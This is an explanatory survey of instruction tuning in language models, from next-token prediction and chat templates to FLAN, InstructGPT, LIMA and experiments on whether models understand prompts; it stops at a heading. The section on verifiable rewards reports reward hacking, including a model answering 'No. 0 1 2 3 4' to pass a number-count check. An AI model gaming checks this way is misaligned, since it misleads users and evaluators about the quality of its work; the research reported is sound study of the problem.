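# How fine-tuned language models follow instructions, and how far this controls their outputs

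## From continuing text to answering requests

A language model follows instructions when it carries out a request written in ordinary language, such as to summarise a page or keep to two paragraphs. Developers first train the model only to continue text, using an enormous corpus largely from the web, and then train it on a far smaller set of requests and good responses. Most people first encountered the result in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Researchers still disagree about what the second stage does to a model and how far written instructions then control its output.

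### Next-token prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. After "The capital of the United States is", a good model gives "Washington" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over real text and adjusts the model's parameters at each step to make the actual next token slightly more probable. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

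Nothing in that procedure separates a request from any other sentence. A base model given "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" continues with whatever its training text makes likely, which may be another request, because the web has plenty of lists of such lines. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give "Give me a recipe for cake" as an example of the continuations that tuning has to eliminate. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described the same behaviour in GPT-3, the company's 175-billion-parameter model, to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*. A user who typed "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" might get back "Please explain climate change to a six-year old". This is a reasonable prediction of text, since a page of essay prompts looks like that. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training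 language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The term "base model" has since become looser. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 maths questions without any formatting, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output answered the question or continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered 100% of the time. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". They guess that Qwen's developers mixed question-and-answer text into the pretraining data. If so, some base models have already had a form of instruction tuning, and anyone who attributes an ability to "pretraining alone" needs to know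 what the pretraining text contained.

### Instruction tuning, step by step

Instruction tuning further trains a base model on instructions paired with responses the developers want. People write some of these responses and other models generate the rest. The training algorithm is the same as in pretraining, but the data, its layout, and the tokens that count toward the loss are different.

The layout comes from a chat template, a short piece of code that turns a conversation into one flat string of tokens. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook on post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining), describes a typical template, in which special tokens open and close each message and label it with a role. System messages hold standing instructions from whoever runs the application, such as to talk like a pirate. User messages hold what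 the person typed, and assistant messages hold the model's responses. When someone uses the finished model, the software fills in the system and user messages and adds the marker that opens an assistant message. The model then continues the text, as it did before fine-tuning. But in its tuning data the text after that marker was always a response, so a response is now the likely continuation. Generation stops when the model produces the token that closes the message.

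So a chat model is still a next-token predictor, filling in the missing turn of a transcript. The words that label each turn seem to matter little. Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with the letters A and B, and their conclusions held. But an unfamiliar layout can matter a lot. Liu and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks when given only the question. When they wrapped the same questions in a template that introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant, with tags for reasoning and answer, the average fell to 0.0%.

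What training minimises is the instruction-tuning loss. For one pair it is

loss = −log p(response | instruction)

that is, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole response when the instruction stands before it. Training averages this over all the pairs. Because the model predicts one token at a time, the loss splits into a sum with one term per response token, and each term depends on the instruction and on the response tokens so far.

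For example, the instruction could be "What is the capital of France?" and the response "Paris." This example treats the response as three tokens: the word, the full stop and the end marker. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Response token | Probability before tuning | −log | Probability after tuning | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
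| . | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| end marker | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| whole response | 0.0025 | 5.99 | 0.84 | 0.18 |

Before tuning, much of the probability at the first position is on "What", the opening of "What is the capital of Germany?". The probabilities over the vocabulary add up to one, so making "Paris" more likely makes "What" and the other alternatives less likely. The token that ends the response also matters, because little in a base model's training teaches it to stop after one short answer. The RLHF Book includes a small script that shows this change during the tuning of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. At step 0, the model rambles and repeats the prompt. A few hundred steps later, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

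The table has no row for the question's tokens. They are part of the model's input and affect every prediction, but developers usually leave them out of the loss, a practice called prompt masking. Users supply the instructions, so the model doesn't need to get better at predicting them. (In longer conversations, developers mask the user's turns and train on either every assistant turn or only the last one.) Including the instruction tokens in the loss sometimes works better. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests this on Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. With a dataset of 13,533 examples that had long instructions and short responses, the change raised the model's win rate from 4.42% to 9.78% on AlpacaEval 1.0, where another language model judges which of two responses is better. With LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples,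 the win rate barely changed (33.06% to 32.94%). Shi and colleagues think the extra loss helps by reducing overfitting, which is worst when the responses are short or the examples few. Hewitt and colleagues instead removed the instruction from the input altogether, an experiment that bears on what pretraining supplies.

### FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT

Researchers developed the method in 2021, while looking for one model that could do many language tasks without separate training for each. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets, covering tasks such as translation and sentiment classification, and wrote ten instruction templates for each. They grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on all but one cluster, and tested it on the remaining one. The tuned model,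 FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the prompts contained no worked examples.

They also tried removing the instructions from the tuning data, leaving either bare inputs and outputs or just the name of the dataset. Models tuned on either version did much worse on unseen tasks, so practice on many tasks alone could not explain the gain. When they varied model size, they found that tuning hurt performance on unseen tasks at eight billion parameters and below. That limit no longer held by 2024, when Hewitt and colleagues and Shi and colleagues were both routinely instruction-tuning seven-billion-parameter models.

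In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment at the same time with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. T0 has a different architecture, in which one part reads the input and another generates the output, and they trained it to generate only the target. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. Training on more wordings per dataset also raised the median score on held-out tasks and made scores vary less between wordings.

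FLAN and T0 learned from tasks that researchers could score automatically, but Ouyang and colleagues found that users of OpenAI's interface mostly wanted other things. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of their prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to similar prompts, fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, and then trained it further on human rankings. People preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." People preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN data in 78% of comparisons. Some of that margin comes from the extra training on rankings,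 but the version trained only on the contractors' responses also did slightly better than the versions trained on FLAN and T0 data.

Hewitt and colleagues recount that after ChatGPT, people building instruction datasets shifted from academic tasks to goals users might have. In the lectures that accompany the RLHF Book, Lambert credits Alpaca, OpenAssistant and Tülu with making the recipe open and reproducible. Training on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs made a Llama model follow instructions well enough to surprise people at the time.

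### What preference optimisation and checkable rewards add

A demonstration shows the model one good response, but not which of two passable responses is better. People can often judge that even when they could not write down a rule for it, and preference optimisation trains on such judgements. In the InstructGPT version, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a separate model, the reward model, learned to give each response a score. For each pair, its loss is −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other), where σ converts the difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first response. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained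 on demonstrations. The reliability of the judgements limits this training signal, and Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Tülu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) uses direct preference optimisation, a later method that also learns from comparisons.

Code can check some requirements without a judge, such as a word count or a ban on a particular word. *Tülu 3* named training on the results of such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, apply it to constraints, which are single requirements on the output. They add constraints to an ordinary request, sample 16 responses, run one checking function per constraint, and sum the results into a reward. The algorithm then makes the responses that scored above their group's average more probable. Peng and colleagues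 (2025), in *VerIF*, extend this to requirements such as style by using a language model to judge what code cannot. *STAIF* (2026) describes the gains from the method in *Tülu 3* as modest; later work builds rewards from checklists specific to each instruction.

Such a reward covers only the constraint. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separates the request (what to do) from the constraints (conditions on how to do it), and measures both across five training set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on the constraint checks alone raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but the quality of the answer to the request, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. With an added bonus for responses that were still plausible answers to the request without its constraints,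 quality held at 4.59 and constraint satisfaction reached 34.64, so a good part of the original gain came from giving worse answers.

### Three questions in one

Whether a model follows instructions can mean at least three things: what training changed in the model, whether the meaning of the instruction drives the output, or how often the output complies. The answers can differ. A model that always writes short replies will satisfy "use fewer than 100 words" every time without using the instruction at all. Another model may use the instruction's meaning and still exceed the limit by three words.

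Pattern continuation means producing the text that usually follows text of a given form, whether or not the instruction's meaning plays any part. Understanding, in the sense that experiments can test, means that the output changes when the instruction's meaning changes and stays consistent when only the wording does. For example, changing "summarise this in three sentences" to "summarise this in four sentences" should add a sentence to the summary, while rewording it as "give me a three-sentence summary" should leave the length unchanged. This definition does not address whether the model experiences meaning.

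Output control is the degree to which the output meets a stated requirement. A pass mark alone can be a poor measure of it. Yoon and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked for an explanation, with the added constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers. The model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check and would count as a success on benchmarks that score only constraints. Judges gave that response 2.00 out of 10, against 9.33 for the answer the same model wrote without the constraint.

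Sanh and colleagues noted in 2021 that most researchers thought models were learning to read prompts as instructions, but took no position themselves. Researchers have since divided among three views of what the model learns. The first is that the model matches patterns, producing the kind of text that goes with a prompt of a given form, and that the instruction's meaning affects the output less than it appears to. Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave this view early support in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, where they found that models learned as fast from irrelevant templates as from instructive ones. The second view is that pretraining supplies the ability and tuning exposes it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented InstructGPT this way because its fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.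 The third view is that the model forms an internal state representing the task the instruction asked for, and uses that state to produce the response. Pretraining could itself build such a state, so evidence for the third view need not count against the second.

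## The view that models follow instructions by matching patterns

On the pattern-matching view, a tuned model responds to "Summarise this article" with a summary because summaries usually followed such requests in its training data. A base model continues an essay prompt with another essay prompt for the same reason. The tuned model only needs associations between features of prompts (such as the word "summarise", or two sentences and a question mark) and features of the responses that usually follow. Enough of these associations could cover most of what users ask for. If this view is right, then when a prompt's form suggests one output and its meaning suggests another, the model should produce the output that matches the form.

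In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave a related account, in which a chat model plays a character, usually a helpful assistant. In one of their examples, a model playing twenty questions is supposed to have an object in mind but need not have settled on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and a user who regenerates the final turn may get a different object that fits them just as well. On this account, the model complies with a request because the character would. That leaves open whether the meaning of the request matters, since a model playing a helpful assistant would still have to write a three-sentence summary when the user asks for one.

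### Form and meaning

The best-known theoretical argument for scepticism comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent that someone uses it to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. The intent involves something outside language. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. A text corpus contains only form, their term for what is observable about language, such as marks on a page. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on text alone cannot learn the relation between expressions and intents, however much text there is.

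Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands. The octopus has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages, and A takes this as a sensible response. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. When Bender and Koller tried a version of that request on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!"

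A current chat model would do better than that, but this doesn't refute the argument, which covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. Bender and Koller exempt models trained on data such as reading comprehension tests, because those data specify how one piece of text relates in meaning to another. Instruction tuning looks like a similar case, since each pair marks one text as an instruction and the other as a suitable response. They also argue that a model trained on Java code alone could not learn what the code does when it runs. But public code includes tests that list inputs with their expected outputs, and they accept that a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial access to meaning. Ordinary web text also contains questions with answers and requests with responses, so few real models clearly meet the condition "trained only on form".

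Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object to the assumption that meaning depends on reference to things in the world. People understand "justice" without having an object to point to, and can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this theory, known as conceptual role semantics, the meaning of "stamp" lies largely in its relations to payment, letters and delivery. Text carries information about those relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They don't claim that models have everything humans have, and accept that the octopus lacks other parts of the role, such as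 what a coconut looks like.

Piantadosi and Hill's reply sets a demanding standard. Much of their evidence is that models place related words close together in their internal space, roughly as people would. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role semantics traditionally also requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. Piantadosi and Hill's own example is the symbol AND, which means logical conjunction only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Likewise, a model that has the concept "incorrect" should respond differently to "give a correct answer" and "give an incorrect answer", however close together the two phrases are in its internal space.

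Philosophers still defend the sceptical position. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the conceptual-role reply and maintains that even "and" is meaningless when a language model outputs it. "And" is the kind of word that suits conceptual-role theory best, because a student can learn its meaning as a pair of inference rules. Others grant that reference matters but argue that models can refer to things. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has long used his name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Mandelkern and Linzen the suggestion that a model trained on that community's text may inherit reference in the same way. It also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language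 in some non-trivial sense.

Little of this dispute bears directly on whether instructions control outputs. A model whose outputs are meaningless in the philosophers' sense could still pass the behavioural test of understanding, which measures only how the model's output responds to changes in the instruction.

### Why "it only predicts tokens" leaves the question open

Sceptics sometimes argue that a model can't be using meaning because it is trained to predict tokens. Piantadosi and Hill reply that only the relations among a system's internal states can show what it represents, not its architecture, training data or objective. Some researchers have since looked inside models for states that represent the instruction. The loss used in instruction tuning, −log p(response | instruction), gives a simpler reason to doubt the sceptics' inference.

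Tuning data might contain the same article many times, with half the instructions asking for a summary in three sentences and half for one in four, and responses that comply. At the end of the third sentence, a model that doesn't use the number can do no better than assign a probability of 0.5 to stopping and 0.5 to continuing, which gives a loss of −log 0.5, or about 0.69, at that token. A model that uses the number can bring the loss close to zero, so training favours using it. If the instructions always asked for three sentences, both models could reach a loss near zero, and training would not favour the one that uses the number.

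Both models only predict tokens. The two cases differ in whether the response can be predicted from the rest of the data. If it can, a model can learn to do the task without learning to use the instruction. This could easily happen in collections of academic datasets, where the input often reveals the task. For example, a passage followed by a question shows that the task is to answer the question, even without an instruction. Even a model that responds to the word "three" may have learned only that one cue, so the test also has to include reworded instructions.

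Experimenters therefore learn most from prompts where a model that ignores the instruction would give the wrong output. Several early experiments did not use such prompts.

### Irrelevant, misleading and negated instructions

*The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) gave written instructions to GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. The hardest tasks used guidelines written for crowd workers who create datasets. The easiest was to give the nth word of a sentence, which GPT-2 did correctly 2.0% of the time. Writing "the" every time would have scored 6.4%. GPT-2 listed all the nouns in a sentence correctly in 9.0% of cases, and in 3.5% when the instruction added a condition, such as only plural nouns that start with a vowel. Efrat and Levy scored generously, ignoring anything the model wrote after a correct answer.

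GPT-2's errors look like pattern continuation. When told to write questions about the highlights of a news story, it simply added more highlights in 24% of outputs. The task prohibited "why" questions and most "how" questions, yet 49% of outputs contained at least one prohibited question. In a task that asked for alternative photo captions, 19% of outputs contained further instructions. GPT-2 had no instruction tuning, though, and Efrat and Levy noted that a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might do better. Two instruction-tuned models, T0 and FLAN, appeared the following year.

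In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick tested T0, GPT-3 and several smaller models on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates to put around the two sentences. Some contained the right question, while others contained a different question or an irrelevant remark, such as a sentence about how long to boil bonito flakes. The most striking result came from T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets. With no worked examples, it scored 78% both when the template asked "Are we justified in saying" the second sentence and when it asked "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%.

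The choice of answer words mattered more than the instruction. When ALBERT, a model of 235 million parameters, was trained on 32 examples with the "yes" and "no" labels swapped, its median accuracy was 22.2 points lower than with the correct labels. T0 with three billion parameters learned faster from a misleading question with yes-or-no answers than from a proper question whose answers were "cat" and "dog". Instructions still affected T0++. With no worked examples, it did significantly better on proper templates than on every other kind, although some individual bad templates did as well as good ones.

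The argument relied on the untested assumption that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. The original paper called it difficult to imagine a human scoring 72% when the only text between the two sentences was a complaint about inflections in Middle English. Two years later, the same researchers and two colleagues gave the test to crowd workers, who scored 79% with that template, while the models scored between 67% and 83% (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*). When a prompt contains no usable instruction, people apparently guess that they should judge whether one sentence supports the other. Good scores with irrelevant prompts are therefore very weak evidence about whether a model understands instructions.

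The results were different for misleading prompts. Webson and colleagues chose sentence pairs for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers, so each response showed which task the respondent was doing. People did the stated task. T0++, Flan-T5 (another instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters) and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge inference instead. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern but varied a lot between templates. It judged inference every time with one template that asked whether the two sentences had the same meaning. Webson and colleagues suggest that more pretraining, better tuning data or training on human feedback may explain GPT-4's improvement, but OpenAI had published too little about the model for them to tell.

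Negation provides an equally clean test, because the correct answer to a negated prompt is the opposite of the correct answer to the original. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) wrote negated versions of the prompts for nine datasets, such as "Complete the sentence with an inappropriate ending", and had models choose among supplied answers. Larger versions of GPT-3 did better on the original prompts, as usual, but worse on the negated ones, and the average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every size.

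Both findings can be explained by models ignoring the negation. Suppose a model has accuracy a under the original prompt and picks exactly the same answers under the negated one. Its accuracy on the negated prompt is then 1 − a, which falls as the model gets better at the task, and the average of the two scores is one half whatever a is. By the standard of conceptual role, these models were not combining "incorrect" with "answer".

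Instruction tuning didn't fix this. InstructGPT did slightly better than GPT-3 on negated prompts, but both InstructGPT and T0 still did worse on them as model size increased. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on negated prompts, scores on negated prompts rose and scores on original prompts fell, leaving the average at about 50% again. That is what would happen if the models had learned to choose the wrong answer whatever the prompt asked. Three 13-year-olds did 100 of the items, and the best method scored 31.3 points below them on average. Jang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining text contains far more requests for correct answers than for incorrect ones, which would strongly bias large models toward correct answers, but they didn't test this. None of these experiments covers a model later than 2023, so the sensitivity of current models to wording has to be measured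 separately.

### Tuning on stripped definitions and wrong answers

The experiments so far altered the prompt and observed the model's response. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) instead altered the instructions during tuning to find out what the model learns from them. They used a public collection of 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks that the model had not seen. Each prompt contains a task definition, one or two worked examples, and the item to solve. Their main model was a T5 with 770 million parameters, tuned on between 10 and 800 items per task.

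They compared three kinds of task definition. The original definition was a full description, such as "Your job is to choose the middle statement that makes the story incoherent", with details about answering 1 or 2. The simplified definition kept only the permitted answers, so this example became "Label: 1. Label: 2." Free-text tasks have no labels to list, so their simplified definitions were blank. The empty definition was blank for every task. Each model saw the same kind of definition in training and at test. Models with simplified definitions did almost as well as models with the originals, on both classification and free-text tasks. A similar comparison with a three-billion-parameter T0 gave overall scores of 60.69 and 61.93.

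So the models seemed to use little of a definition except the list of possible answers. But the prompts in the main comparison also contained two correct worked examples, and someone who reads "soda : can. water : ?" with the answer "bottle" hardly needs a definition of the task. The result shows that definitions add little when examples are present, but it doesn't show that models can't use definitions.

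Kung and Peng then left the definitions unchanged and replaced the single worked example in each training prompt with one that had the right format but a wrong answer. With up to 50 training items per task, this made almost no difference to the final scores. With 200, the models trained on correct examples scored slightly higher. But wrong examples at test lowered the scores of every model, including the one trained on wrong examples. The biggest drops came on analogy tasks like the one about soda and water, where the example shows which relation to apply. The tuned models were evidently using the content of examples, even when the examples in their training had wrong answers.

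#### Guessing among the labels

To find out why tuning improved scores, Kung and Peng built a baseline that picks at random from the permitted labels for each classification task. It scored 42.6%. The T5 model scored 12.78% before tuning and 43% after tuning on very little data, about the same as random guessing. The share of its answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%, which took only one training item per task. Nearly all of the early improvement therefore came from answering in the right format. With 200 items per task, the score reached 52%.

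This is the strongest single result for the pattern-matching view, but it shows only that a benchmark score can rise sharply without the model getting better at choosing the right answer. The test tasks were new to the model and their labels varied from task to task, so to answer with a permitted label 97% of the time, it had to take many of the labels from the prompt. It was therefore using part of the instruction. Labels that recur across tasks, such as "yes" and "no", would have made this easier, so the 97% figure overstates how much the model used the prompt.

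Wrongly formatted answers can also make a model score lower than one that is worse at the tasks. T0 scored 34.03% on the classification tasks, below random guessing, because only about 65% of its answers were permitted labels. Kung and Peng then used constrained decoding, which allows a model to output only text that matches one of the labels. T0's score rose to 51.31%, overtaking their own kind of tuned model, which rose only from 44.29% to 47.12%.

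#### Where stripping the definition does hurt

Kung and Peng added a test of the seven-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, which appeared after they had submitted their paper. They also trained Alpaca and its base model, LLaMA, on the task collection. Each prompt contained one worked example. Classification scores are percentages of exact matches, and free-text scores measure overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

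| Model | Classification, original definition | Classification, simplified | Free text, original definition | Free text, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no further training | 45.08 | 41.66 | 44.40 | 34.80 |
| LLaMA, trained on the collection | 59.19 | 56.61 | 48.80 | 45.75 |
| Alpaca, trained on the collection | 59.33 | 56.17 | 48.69 | 45.69 |

Without further training, Alpaca scored 9.6 points lower on free-text tasks when the task definition was removed, and about 3 points lower on classification tasks. Kung and Peng infer that Alpaca needs a well-written definition to do free-text tasks well. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model takes only the format from its instructions.

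The small loss on classification doesn't show that Alpaca ignored the definitions there. Its score with full definitions was 45.08%, and random guessing gets about 42.6%, so the score had little room to fall. The simplified definitions also still listed the labels on classification tasks, whereas on free-text tasks they were empty. Classification tasks with few labels are a poor test of whether a model used the instruction, because it can score respectably by guessing or by recognising the task from its input. Free-text tasks allow far more wrong answers, and without a definition the model has to infer the task from one example and the item itself.

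### Damaged instructions in newer models

Kung and Peng used no models larger than seven billion parameters. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned newer base models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, with up to 72 billion parameters. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in the instructions in their tuning data and left the responses unchanged. The eight-billion-parameter Llama, tuned on instructions whose words were in completely random order, scored 62.3 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 60.9 when tuned on intact instructions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 58.0, compared with 56.0.

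Alajrami and colleagues suggest that such noise may discourage a model from relying on particular phrasings. The differences are about as large as the reported variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that the shuffling did no harm. Even that is weaker evidence that models don't read instructions than it seems, because a shuffled instruction still contains the word "summarise" or "translate". The benchmark prompts also included three worked examples for BBH and eight for GSM8K, so a model could infer the task mostly from those.

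The same study also damaged the instructions at test. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, tuned on intact instructions, scored 81.8 on BBH with intact test prompts and 70.1 when all of them were damaged. A version tuned entirely on damaged instructions scored 81.7 and 70.8. Damage at test therefore lowered scores by about 11 points, while damage in training changed them by less than one. Some of the loss at test was unavoidable, because the damaged text in BBH can include the question. In a published example, the model still chose the right adjective order when the question contained misspellings or lacked its small grammatical words. It chose wrongly when "following" replaced "correct", or when the words "sentence" and "order" were missing. Alajrami and colleagues show only four such cases, each with two options, but they are consistent with a model that depends on the words that carry the meaning.

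Kung and Peng's results show the same asymmetry between training and test. Wrong examples did little harm in training but clear harm at test. Removing the definitions lowered free-text scores by about 3 points when the models had also been trained without them, and by 9.6 points for Alpaca, when they were missing only at test. Experiments on training data show what a model learns from its tuning pairs, and they support the pattern-matching view, since much of what these models learned was which answers are allowed and what a response should look like. In experiments at test, which show what the tuned model uses, the content of the prompt often mattered. If tuning did not teach the models to use that content, they must have been able to do so beforehand. Kung and Peng write in their limitations that pretrained models may already have some understanding of instructions, which they did not study.

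## The view that pretraining supplies the ability and tuning exposes it

If tuning did not teach these models to use the content of a prompt, they probably learned to do so in pretraining. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this idea its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means training a model to respond the way users want. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which of the formats it can already produce to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to tune a model well.

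### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues put together 1,000 pairs of requests and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 400 from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow (with an article's title as the request and its text as the response), 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of academic tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this set, without reinforcement learning.

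Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and in 65% at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of LIMA's responses and judged that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. LIMA also met the requirements of 16 out of 20 prompts whose format resembled nothing in the training data.

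A thousand examples can't teach a model to plan a trip, write stand-up comedy and speculate about alternate history, so LIMA must have been able to do much of this before tuning. The result is weaker evidence about whether further examples would help. Zhou and colleagues found sharply diminishing returns from adding examples without adding variety to the requests, but they measured this on a seven-billion-parameter model, with ChatGPT scoring helpfulness. Their careful selection of examples may not have mattered much. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Long Is More for Alignment*, took the 1,000 pairs with the longest responses from standard datasets, and GPT-4 and PaLM-2 consistently preferred the resulting models to those tuned on sets like LIMA's. The long responses may have taught the models more, or the judges may just prefer longer answers.

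### How few token choices change

To study the effect of tuning, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, took the responses of tuned models and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position, given the same text up to that point. According to Hewitt and colleagues, the two models chose the same token at roughly 78% of positions, and the tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three at roughly 92%.

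These figures make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model is continuing a response that the tuned model began, and most words in an English sentence are easy to predict from the ones before. Once a response starts with "The capital of France is", almost any language model will add "Paris". A base model that would never have started the response can still predict most of the rest. The tokens that change may also be hard to identify. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but the strong program's advantage comes mostly from finding the other 5%.

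Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour without changing the base model's parameters, by giving it a prompt with a description of the task and a few worked examples. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, later tried this prompt on Llama-2 and compared the results with Llama-2-chat, the version its developers had tuned. On the model with seven billion parameters, the prompt removed nearly all the harm from responses to dangerous requests, lowering the harm score from 3.84 to 1.29, compared with 1.00 for the chat model. It hardly helped with school maths problems, raising accuracy from 3.7% to 4.9%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. On the model with 13 billion parameters, it raised maths accuracy more, from 6.6% to 17.7%, compared with 32.4% for the chat model.

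Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, got closer to full recovery. They gave base models worked examples and rough hints about what the response should contain. The base models' responses were then as similar to tuned models' responses as those were to one another. They count this as further evidence for the hypothesis. But the hints supply some of the content, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a base model can write such a response than that it can work out which response the request calls for.

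### Tuning on responses without instructions

In all of these experiments, the model still saw requests paired with responses, either in its tuning data or in its prompt. It could have learned from them how one relates to the other. Kung and Peng had removed task definitions from their prompts, but kept the worked examples. Hewitt and colleagues removed everything. They fine-tuned on the responses in the LIMA data and put an empty string where each instruction had been, so the loss for one example was

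loss = −log p(response | empty string)

This procedure, which they call response tuning, can teach a model what good responses look like in general, but not which response goes with which instruction. Hewitt recalls expecting it to produce a nonsense model and running the experiment only to make sure.

The model tuned only on responses still followed instructions. Hewitt and colleagues used AlpacaEval, with a correction for response length, to compare it with a model tuned on the same data with the instructions included. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3%, and the untuned base model won 2.4%. The researchers always took the most probable token when generating text, so a response had to be the model's most probable output at each step, not just something it would produce occasionally.

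One possible explanation is that many responses begin by restating the question, which would still show the model some of the instructions. Hewitt and colleagues found that 99 of the 1,030 responses did this and had GPT-4 rewrite them. When they repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo-7B, the win rate was 43.3% with the rewritten responses and 43.7% with the originals.

#### Ranking responses

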